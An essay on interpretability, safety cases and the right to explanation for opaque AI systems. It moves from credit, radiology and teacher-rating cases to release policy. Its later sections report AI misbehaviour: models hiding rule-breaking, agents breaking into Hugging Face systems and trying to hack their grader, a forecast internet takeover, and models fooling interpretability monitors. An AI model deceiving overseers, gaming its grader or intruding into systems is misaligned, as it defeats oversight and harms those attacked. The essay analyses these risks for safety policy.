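The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. These cases show that a single bad change can pass ordinary checks, so exceptional stealth may not be necessary. Because both were accidents, they do not prove that a scheming model could do as much damage without concealment.

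DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of stealth and awareness. The reviewers judged that these tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the argument needs, that the model lacked them in real use. DeepMind had also not proved that the model was trying its best. The reviewers added that, based on experience in other safety-critical industries, behavioural tests of a black box cannot by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision.

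Several of the gaps did not concern the model's internals, and DeepMind could presumably have filled them without any interpretability research. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model or for what, and Google has about 185,000 employees. It also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply a definition. Even a requirement to describe only the system's role and inputs would have closed part of the gap.

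The review has limits. The reviewers judged the document as the basis for a release decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop the review method. The reviewers found that the argument fell short but did not find that the model was dangerous, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, which made their review possible.

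Such scrutiny remains largely optional. An April 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

### Three separate questions

Release tests show how a system behaved. A safety case is about whether its risk is acceptable in a particular setting, and a description is about what the system does and why. A system can pass any one of these gates and fail the other two:

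- A chatbot refuses every dangerous request in its developer's tests. Nobody can explain how it decides, and the developer has not considered who will use it or whether it recognised the tests. It passes only the tests.
- A dam's control program consists of one rule, which opens every gate fully when the water reaches five metres. Anyone can understand it, but in the first simulation it floods the village downstream. It passes only the description requirement.
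- A language model invents names for towns in a video game. It fails its developer's test of originality, and nobody can explain its choices. A writer reads the list before using it, and a bad name harms nobody. It passes only the safety case.

A system that passes one gate can therefore still fail another. But in practice the gates may be related, since a company that understands its system will often test it better and make a stronger safety case for it.

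### Three systems under the three gates

The differences matter more for systems that organisations might want to use. Suppose the bank's credit scorer is a neural network that approves or refuses applicants automatically. A hospital has a neural-network classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a radiologist also reads every image. A technology company offers the public a general-purpose agent that can browse the web, write code and send email. The verdicts below depend on these assumptions.

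| System | Release tests | Safety case | Description requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer | Pass. It predicts defaults well on past loans, and its error rates are similar for men and women. | Pass if the case covers only deaths and large-scale damage. Uncertain if it also covers wrongful refusals. | Fail. The bank cannot reliably tell an applicant why the model refused her. |
| Radiology classifier | Pass. It meets its accuracy target. | Pass for the types of X-ray machine in the tests, with a radiologist reading every image. | Fail. The hospital can state its role and inputs but not its reasoning. |
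| General-purpose agent | Pass, with safeguards. | Not established. The setting is very broad and the evidence is weak. | Fail. Its role and inputs vary from task to task, and its reasoning is opaque. |

The credit scorer passes the release tests but fails the description requirement because tests measure its performance across many applicants, whereas a description has to cover the individual applicant. If 5% of the bank's refusals are mistakes, the bank can report that rate and a regulator can decide whether to tolerate it. But a refused applicant still can't tell whether her refusal was a mistake, or what she would have to correct. A points-based scorecard would pass the description requirement but might narrowly miss a demanding accuracy target.

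The safety case for the scorer depends on what counts as harm. Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, such as the deaths of 1,000 people, which no credit model will cause. A financial regulator could instead set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. The bank would then have a much harder case to make, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

With the radiology classifier, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 90% of the pneumonia cases in the test come from fixed X-ray machines and 10% from portable ones. If the classifier finds 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, its overall rate is:

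(0.90 × 95%) + (0.10 × 70%) = 92.5%

The classifier would meet a target of 90% while missing nearly a third of the cases on portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients who are too ill to move. A careful safety case would exclude portable machines from the setting, but only if someone had thought to separate the results by machine. An accurate description might have revealed, before anyone suspected a problem, that the classifier was relying on the word "portable", as the network in Rudin's example did.

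A strict description requirement would still keep the classifier out of use on the fixed machines, where it works well and a radiologist checks its results. If the classifier catches cases that radiologists miss, that strictness would harm patients. The narrow safety case seems to lead to the better decision here, provided that the radiologist actually reads every image.

The agent passes its release tests because the policy covers a short list of dangers and allows safeguards to offset a dangerous score. Its developer would find it harder to make a safety case, which would have to cover everything that millions of people might ask the agent to do. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk of such a system individually. Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether Gemini's good test results carry over to real use, and the same doubt would apply to the agent's.

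Narrowing the agent's job would help with both gates it fails. If the bank used it only to collect missing documents, with an officer approving each request, the bank could state the agent's role exactly and would have far fewer risks to assess. The agent's reasoning would still be just as opaque, so it would fail a requirement that covered all three parts of a description.

### A description as evidence in a safety case

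A developer can use a description to support a claim in a safety case, so a regulator does not have to choose between the gates. Suppose the developer has retrained the hospital's classifier, and the hospital wants to extend its use to portable machines. The top claim of the safety case is that the classifier is safe to use on both kinds of machine. One sub-claim might be that it responds to signs of disease in the lungs and ignores any text on the image.

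The developer can test that sub-claim from outside by covering the word "portable" and checking whether the results change. This works for a shortcut that someone already suspects. For shortcuts that nobody has thought of, the developer would do better to find out which features of the image the result depends on, and confirm this by intervening on the model. A description confirmed this way gives the hospital a reason to expect the test results to hold for untested images.

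Partial findings are also more useful in a safety case than under a description requirement. He and colleagues could certify, with a known error rate, that certain components of a model were enough to produce a behaviour. This finding is far too limited to describe the model, but it could support one sub-claim in a safety case. Similarly, Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed very little about how the model worked, but it showed that the company should not take a perfect test score at face value.

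A reviewer would have to check such evidence as critically as any test result. A circuit that changes when the analyst picks another defensible setting, as most circuits did in Mahale's study, should count as weak evidence. The safety case at least gives the reviewer a place to record that judgement, because the developer has to state which claims depend on the circuit and its confidence in each.

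The simpler parts of a description belong in the safety case's stated setting. The developer must specify what the system includes, what information it receives and who acts on its output before a reviewer can know which system the argument is about.

### What is lost if behavioural evidence may take its place

Buhl and colleagues say an advantage of safety cases is that developers can choose whatever methods suit the system. Most developers would probably choose tests, which are cheaper than interpretability research and work on any model. A rule that accepted "a description or equivalent behavioural evidence" would therefore produce few descriptions of opaque systems.

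The first loss would be the ability to work out what a system will do in a case nobody has tried. The bank can see from a scorecard how it would treat a 90-year-old with no income and a large balance, even if no such person has ever applied. With a neural network, the bank has to think of that case and run it. Tests can cover many unusual cases, but only those someone has imagined or that already appear in the data.

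Behavioural evidence also cannot always distinguish a system that works for the right reasons from one that doesn't, as He and colleagues showed with their pair of networks. If a model recognises every test, its developer will likewise struggle to tell whether it is aligned or only behaves well when it expects to be tested. Evidence from inside the model can sometimes help.

The bank can still rerun the model and tell the refused applicant what would have changed the result, but she would not learn how the facts combine to produce it.

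Little would be lost for some systems, such as spam filters, because users soon report mistakes and the company can restore a message in seconds. Hospitals fall in between, since they can often find out within days whether a patient had pneumonia, but a missed case may already have done harm. Lenders get the least feedback, because a refused application leaves no repayment record to check.

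## Whether people are owed reasons that opaque systems cannot give

A bank can show that its neural network makes few mistakes, and a refused applicant may still feel wronged because nobody can tell her why it refused her. Her complaint is about fairness, not safety, and it leads to a separate argument against letting opaque systems decide:

1. People need reasons for decisions that seriously affect them, so that they can contest mistakes and plan their lives.
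2. An opaque system cannot supply those reasons.
3. An opaque system should therefore not make such decisions.

This is a moral argument, so it would apply even to people whom neither the GDPR nor American credit law protects.

### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the first premise in the most detail in *The Right to Explanation*. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He cannot show that he is innocent, and because he never learns the rules, he cannot avoid punishment by obeying them.

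Vredenburgh says that Josef K. lacks informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly or unfairly. People need these abilities most when they deal with powerful institutions they cannot realistically avoid, among which she includes private institutions that control access to important goods.

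An important interest is not enough to create a right. On the account that Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a right limits what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect a weighty and widely shared interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence that something went wrong, using the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known that they had grounds to complain. They would have needed to know what the test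 was supposed to measure and why the employers thought it mattered.

Vredenburgh argues for a right to know the rules behind a decision and the main reasons for those rules. To help people plan, institutions should also explain what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Neither explanation requires tracing what happened inside the system in one person's case.

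One of her examples is an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The program would record her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including when she was claiming benefits, and would send her a debt notice. Once she knows the averaging rule, she can see the error and prove it with her payslips.

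Vredenburgh's conclusion is milder than the numbered argument. She would let an institution use a complex algorithm if simpler rules described it well enough, and would have experts explain those rules to people free of charge, as caseworkers do for welfare claimants. She rules out opaque procedures only when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, and people have no chance to learn how to comply. When an institution distributes benefits, rougher explanations may be enough if they leave the people competing for them equally well placed.

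The weakest part of Vredenburgh's case is her claim that explanations of complex algorithms are "both possible and cheap". She mentions one technique, building a simpler model and checking that its outputs match the original's. The rule about race that seemed to explain COMPAS could have passed that check while misdescribing how COMPAS worked. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who receive them. So if accurate simple rules are harder to find than she assumed, her argument excludes more systems than she expected.

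### The Houston teachers

Vredenburgh also describes teachers in Washington, D.C., who could find nobody to explain the model that had contributed to their dismissal. Teachers in Houston took a similar complaint to court.

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret even from the district. Roughly, it compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was:

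index = (average progress of the teacher's students − state average) / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of the average, a standard error of 1.51 would give her an index of −1.99, while a standard error of 1.49 would give her −2.01 and put her in the lowest category. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

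The district never checked the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Even when someone found an error, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's score.

The union and nine teachers brought four constitutional claims. In May 2017, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected three of them in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* and let the fourth go to trial. The judge held that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and could therefore lose their jobs by mistake without due process. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They had been able to question the laboratory's director but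 could not have their samples retested, because the samples no longer existed.

The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its software. He wrote that if a public agency makes such serious decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". A year later, French judges also moved from a duty to explain to a ban on use.

The district settled the case in October 2017, before trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it. According to the teachers' union in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the promise holds for as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their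 scores. The district could therefore return to such scores if it found a way for teachers to check them.

The ruling gives the numbered argument less support than it may appear to. SAS knew its own equations, so the problem was secrecy rather than a model nobody understood. For this claim, the judge defined an accurate score as one SAS had calculated correctly by its own method from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". They also lost on the claim that the system was too vague for them to know how to improve their ratings. The judge thought general information about it was enough.

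So the court protected the teachers' ability to contest a miscalculation, but not their ability to plan or to demand a sensible method. A district that used a neural network could arguably satisfy the ruling by giving the teachers' experts the weights and all the data. The experts could rerun the network and confirm each score without knowing why it rated one teacher above another.

### Whether people give better reasons

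In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) object that critics of opaque algorithms expect more from machines than from people. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed applicant than for an unshaven one. The checker would presumably cite income in the refusal letter, and might sincerely believe that was the reason. Research also suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors, and appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

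Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (summarised in Emma Young, 2022).

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation. But they think it should require the kind of reasons people normally give one another, such as which factors counted and how heavily, rather than an account of the system's internal workings. An insurer might tell a driver that her experience lowered her predicted risk of an accident and her night driving raised it. They criticise the House of Lords committee's proposed ban because it would require more than this and would keep deep learning out of the fields where it could do the most good.

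In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, demanding more transparency from AI is a mistake. Hill rejects the second premise, and it does look doubtful. If loan officers and neural networks both give poor reasons, a regulator could demand better ones from both, or from whichever is easier to improve.

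Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms are easier to improve than human decision makers, because engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design in a way that nobody can with a brain. They conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms do and should by default hold them to a higher standard. Their example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A control system that relied heavily on one sensor received a false reading and pushed the aircraft's nose down. Investigators needed to know that a single faulty sensor could have this effect, which they could not learn from being told that the system "believed" the aircraft was going up.

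This is a good reason for investigators to demand design details, but the refused applicant would not learn from a neural network's design why it turned her down.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument, which is closer to her problem, is that an image-recognition network may combine the colours of several pixels into a quantity that matches nothing people have a word for. If that quantity determines the result, nobody can truthfully explain the result in ordinary terms. They conclude that such systems need explanations of their design, and therefore a different standard from people. But holding these systems to the same standard as people would already exclude them. If a loan officer must give a true reason that the applicant can understand, a network whose owner cannot give one fails the same test.

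A credit model's inputs, unlike pixels, have familiar names, so it is at least possible to give ordinary reasons for its decisions. Those reasons must also be true, and the evidence about how people explain their decisions doesn't lower that requirement. A loan officer who turns someone down for being unshaven and writes "insufficient income" has misled him. That is a reason to check officers' decisions more carefully, not to let a model's owner mislead people too.

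A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, would keep the existing standard for administrative decisions made with AI, so that the agency remains fully responsible and answers questions in ordinary language. That works if the official's stated reasons decided the case. If the algorithm had already decided it, the official would be in the same position as the officer with the unshaven applicant.

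One argument for a stricter rule for machines is that a single model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of applications. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decisions can also affect many people, as when a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. That seems right, but it still supports demanding more from a model that dozens of banks use than from one loan officer.

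### Justifying a decision without knowing the mechanism

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people who demand to understand algorithms often treat a means as an end. They usually want that understanding in order to get something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it did not discriminate. Treating the lack of interpretability as the problem itself makes other solutions easy to overlook. A regulator could compare how often a bank refuses loans to men and women with similar finances, without looking inside the model.

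*Transparency As Design Publicity* similarly argues that an institution can justify a model by publishing the model's goal and evidence of how well it achieves that goal. On this view, if the goal is justifiable and the institution uses the model consistently, all its decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. A fair exam will likewise sometimes fail a capable student, but students who fail can usually ask for a re-mark. The refused applicant can accept that the bank's procedure is fair overall and still want to know whether her refusal was one of its mistakes.

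Counterfactual explanations address her own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them years before the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation. Their example tells an applicant that the bank refused her because she earned £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have got the loan. To find such a statement, the bank looks for the smallest change in her details that reverses the result. If *x* is her actual details and *x*′ an altered version, it solves:

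minimise distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to model(*x*′) = approve

The explanation she gets depends on how the bank measures distance. Suppose she earns £30,000 and has been in her job for one year, and the model would approve her with either £15,000 more income or three more years in the job. If the bank measures each change as a percentage of her present figure, the income change is smaller, at 50% compared with 300%. The bank could instead divide each change by the amount applicants typically differ. If incomes typically differ by £10,000 and time in a job by four years, the income change counts as 1.5 and the job change as 0.75, so the bank would tell her to stay in her job for three more years. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can realistically change.

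"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" says that counterfactual explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. They are very good for finding wrong data. If an applicant earns £47,000 and the bank's letter gives a different income, she can see at once that the bank has the wrong figure.

Counterfactual explanations are less reliable for planning, because each one assumes that everything else stays the same. To earn £15,000 more, the applicant may have to change jobs, and the model might then lower her score because she is new to the job. Wachter and colleagues made this simplification deliberately, because they thought an accurate model of how a person's circumstances affect one another would be extremely hard to build and to explain to the public.

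A counterfactual also cannot show that a rule is fair. If an employer had told Behm that a "green" score would have got him an interview, he still would not have known why the score mattered. The employer would have to say what the test measured and give evidence that it predicted good work. It could do this without knowing how the test worked internally, as long as the score meant the same for everyone. But a neural network can weigh the same fact differently for different people. A bank using one might have good evidence that short employment generally predicts default and still be unable to justify the weight the network gave it for a particular applicant.

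Krishnan's objection therefore succeeds for most of what people want from an explanation, but some people will want to know whether the model combined the facts about them defensibly. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks the explanations people have moral reasons to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. A supporter of the numbered argument could agree that such explanations are unobtainable and conclude that the systems should not be used to make the decisions.

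### When someone could prefer a worse decision with reasons

Outcomes matter to applicants too. Suppose a scorecard would refuse 600 people who would repay a loan, and a neural network only 500. Requiring the scorecard would then deny 100 more people a loan they deserved, and they would have a complaint of their own. Such a gap probably exists in some cases, though Rudin would question this.

Reasons can close part of the gap, because people who know why a bank refused them can correct its mistakes. The number who remain wrongly refused is:

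initial wrongful refusals × (1 − share put right on appeal)

If a third of the 600 people whom the scorecard wrongly refused won their appeals, but only a tenth of the 500 whom the network wrongly refused did, 400 wrongful refusals would remain under the scorecard and 450 under the network. The scorecard would then be better even for someone who cared only about correct results. With these invented figures, it is better if appeals reverse more than a quarter of its wrongful refusals. A regulator could collect the real figures, though it would also need to count the appeals that led to bad loans. Most people don't appeal without help, which is a good argument for Vredenburgh's free experts.

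When appeals are not enough, whether people are owed reasons depends on the kind of decision. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and others can check it independently, but for some decisions nobody can state the right criteria in advance. An editor choosing a first novel to publish may recognise a good one without being able to say what makes it good. If she could use only reasons that others could check, she would choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz see the same conflict between checkable reasons and good decisions in AI systems. They accept that institutions sometimes owe detailed explanations anyway, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

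Punishment is at the other extreme. A court that convicted people by an accurate but unintelligible method would leave them, like Josef K., unable to know beforehand what would get them punished. Someone could reasonably prefer a somewhat less accurate court with public rules, because the rules let her stay out of trouble. The preference is also reasonable for recurring decisions, such as benefit payments, where people have to organise their lives around the criteria. It would make little sense for a patient who wants to know whether she has pneumonia, because learning the rules can't change the answer and she mainly needs it to be right.

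Vredenburgh's test of what each person could reasonably reject also affects the result. Someone who adds up benefits would choose the network for its 100 extra loans, but Vredenburgh's test compares individuals' complaints. A person whom the network wrongly refuses without a reason arguably has a stronger complaint than one whom the scorecard wrongly refuses with a reason she can contest. If the gap were 100 lives instead of 100 loans, the comparison would favor the network, because the people who died under the scorecard would have the strongest complaint.

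### Which decisions the argument covers

The argument is strongest when an institution that people cannot avoid imposes a serious harm or withholds something they are entitled to, using criteria it could have stated in advance. Criminal penalties, benefit cuts and the dismissal of public employees meet these conditions. Credit is less clear-cut. Vredenburgh treats it as an entitlement, but thinks detailed explanations matter less if lenders must use several different scoring models, since an applicant rejected under one model can try another. The argument gives little support for a general ban on opaque systems in hiring, and almost none for a ban on them in product recommendations.

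How much an institution has to describe depends on what the affected person needs to do.

| What she wants to do | What she needs | Part of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whom to challenge | Whether a person or the system decided | Role |
| Correct wrong data | The facts the system used about her | Inputs |
| Check the calculation | An independent rerun with the same model and data | Inputs, with access to the model |
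| Plan another application | Advice that holds for realistic changes | Reasoning, in outline |
| Challenge an unfair criterion | The main factors, and why they should count | Reasoning, in outline |

The argument therefore requires institutions to explain a system's reasoning, but only at the level of rules and main factors. A bank would have to give a true account of what counted against the applicant and defend why that should count. If it used a neural network, it would also have to show that its short account is accurate for applicants like her. It would not have to find circuits in the network, because Vredenburgh does not ask institutions to explain how code or individual components produced a result.

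An institution that cannot give such an account could still use an opaque system for advice. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) recommends avoiding uses in which AI largely replaces human decision-making and people only check its outputs, but it allows opaque systems to support even high-risk decisions that a person can explain. For example, the bank's network might flag files for a closer look, and an officer would then decide on grounds she can state.

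Houston's school district said its hearings already worked this way, with the score as only one factor an officer might consider. The judge did not believe it, because he thought no hearing officer could freely disregard the score. The district had made low scores a ground for ending contracts and was trying to remove most of the teachers who had them.

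## Whether models that nobody can explain are too risky to release

A person who loses a loan or a job to an opaque system can at least complain. A general-purpose agent could do harm that no complaint would repair, for instance by attacking computer networks, even if it never made a decision about anyone. This possibility is the basis of a safety argument against releasing powerful models that nobody understands:

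1. Tests cover only some of the situations that a model will meet.
2. A capable model may have a harmful tendency that appears only in other situations.
3. Only knowledge of how the model works could rule that out.
4. The harm could be very grave.
5. Developers should therefore not release such a model until somebody has that knowledge.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, supports the claims about tests and hidden tendencies. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model for signs of misalignment before letting staff use it widely as an agent. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to reproduce in a short test. But the case shows that monitoring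 can catch some of what tests miss, even when nobody understands the whole model.

Estimates of how grave the harm could be are forecasts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He says this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

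### What Amodei asked for in April 2025

Amodei makes the safety argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He was "very concerned about deploying such systems without a better handle on interpretability", and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the "country of geniuses" as millions of copies of a system that can work alone on tasks lasting weeks.

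Those are strong words, but they concern future systems, not the models then on sale. They also set a low bar, since "a better handle" is much less than a full explanation and researchers were not totally ignorant even then.

Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He compared this to an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If Amodei's five-to-ten-year estimate and his forecast about AI were both right, the "country of geniuses" would arrive three to nine years before interpretability became reliable.

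He proposed three ways to narrow the gap:

- Companies, universities and independent researchers should put more work into interpretability.
- Governments should use light-touch rules, such as making companies disclose their safety practices and how they use interpretability to test models before release.
- The United States should restrict exports of advanced chips to China. A lead of one or two years would let democracies spend some of it on interpretability before going on to the most powerful systems.

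Amodei did not call for a ban on releasing models that nobody can explain. He thought it made no sense, "at least at this stage", to make companies scan their models, because nobody knew what such a law should require. In a footnote he doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, and compared trying to do so to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

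### What Anthropic has said and done since

In January 2026, Amodei still considered transparency laws the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June he had changed his position, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he called for governments to be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that poses unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

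The government's power to block a release would depend on mandatory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under this form of evaluation-gated release, developers could sell a model that nobody can explain if it did well enough on the tests.

Amodei also explained why he had been wary of detailed rules. When Anthropic wrote fixed safety requirements for its own future models, he said, it risked spending 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. The same worry would apply to a law that specified a particular kind of interpretability evidence, and a legislature takes much longer to amend a statute than a company takes to rewrite its own policy.

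In September, Amodei argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, which he distinguished from halting. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on "how well we can look inside" a model. He proposed five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development, but do not include understanding how a model works.

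Anthropic has also delayed some of its own work. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company had held Mythos back for four months. In November he revealed that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) attributes this delay mainly to the need to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

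These steps go well beyond what Amodei thought feasible in 2025, but the company did not promise to withhold a model until it could explain how the model worked.

Critics doubt that Anthropic should be setting the pace of AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Both points are reasons to have someone other than the developer decide when a model is ready, though neither makes a six-week delay worthless.

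### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied to Amodei's 2025 essay that May. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he now thought that people who rightly distrusted tests of a model's behaviour were not holding interpretability to the same standard. He later added a correction acknowledging that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

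Nanda's claim was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expected that no method then in view, whether it examined the model's internals or only its behaviour, would make such a system safe with high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability tools miss things, and nobody has known correct answers to check their findings against. Much of a model's behaviour may also come from many special cases that no simple description captures. A clever enough model might learn to arrange its internal computation so that the tools give misleading results. Nanda was not very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find something better.

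He recommended treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss is:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

Three checks that each catch 90% of dangerous models would together catch 99.9% if their failures were independent. But if the same models fool all three, the developer still misses 10%. A mediocre check of the model's internals may therefore be more useful than another good behavioural test, as long as it tends to fail in different cases. Independence is hard to establish, and a model that understood all three checks might well defeat them together.

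If Nanda is right, requiring developers to reliably understand how a model works before releasing it could block the release of the most powerful systems indefinitely, but that does not make releasing them acceptable. He saw only three options for superintelligence: not creating it, relying on less powerful AI to discover better methods, or gambling on deploying it without fully reliable safeguards. Someone who shares his pessimism could consistently choose not to create it. His case for layering imperfect safeguards is stronger for the systems that come before superintelligence, which should be easier to test and control.

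### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An investigator can show that a model has a deceptive mechanism by finding one, but must search the whole model to rule out deception or any use of ethnic origin. According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Someone who checked every known feature and found nothing wrong would therefore have examined about 3% of what might be there. The true coverage could be better, because important concepts may be easier to find than obscure ones, but nobody knows by how much.

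Checking features one at a time would not be enough either, because harmless features can combine into a harmful mechanism. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and a mechanism may involve many more than two features.

The investigator also has to know what to look for. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as acting like a fanatically devoted collective that attacked unrelated targets and tried to hack the program grading them. A search for hostility towards people might have found nothing in those agents, because excessive devotion to a task can cause such damage without any hostility.

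*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that interpretability methods regularly revealed internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none. These findings concern particular episodes. For the model as a whole, Anthropic's assessment found no coherent misaligned goals, but still concluded that the remaining risks were not negligible.

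Making release depend on a clean interpretability scan could also make the scan less informative. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which is informative only if the model has not trained on it. He warns developers against training production models on the results or consulting them too often while adjusting the training. A company that could not sell its model until the scan was clean would be under pressure to do both.

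### Medicines whose mechanism nobody knows

A rule that models are safe enough to use only if someone understands how they work would, if applied to drugs, exclude some of the most useful ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable.

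London accepts that some experts can and should explain their decisions. Structural engineers know the forces acting on a bridge well enough to work out from theory whether it will stand. Medical theories are much less complete, so a careful trial is often better evidence than a good explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

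Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the large final trials fail there, usually despite a plausible account of why they should work. London concludes that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it may lead to patients' deaths.

He would let hospitals use each system only for the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. A good score would not be enough on its own, and he would also compare the system with existing care in trials that measure patients' health and keep checking it afterwards.

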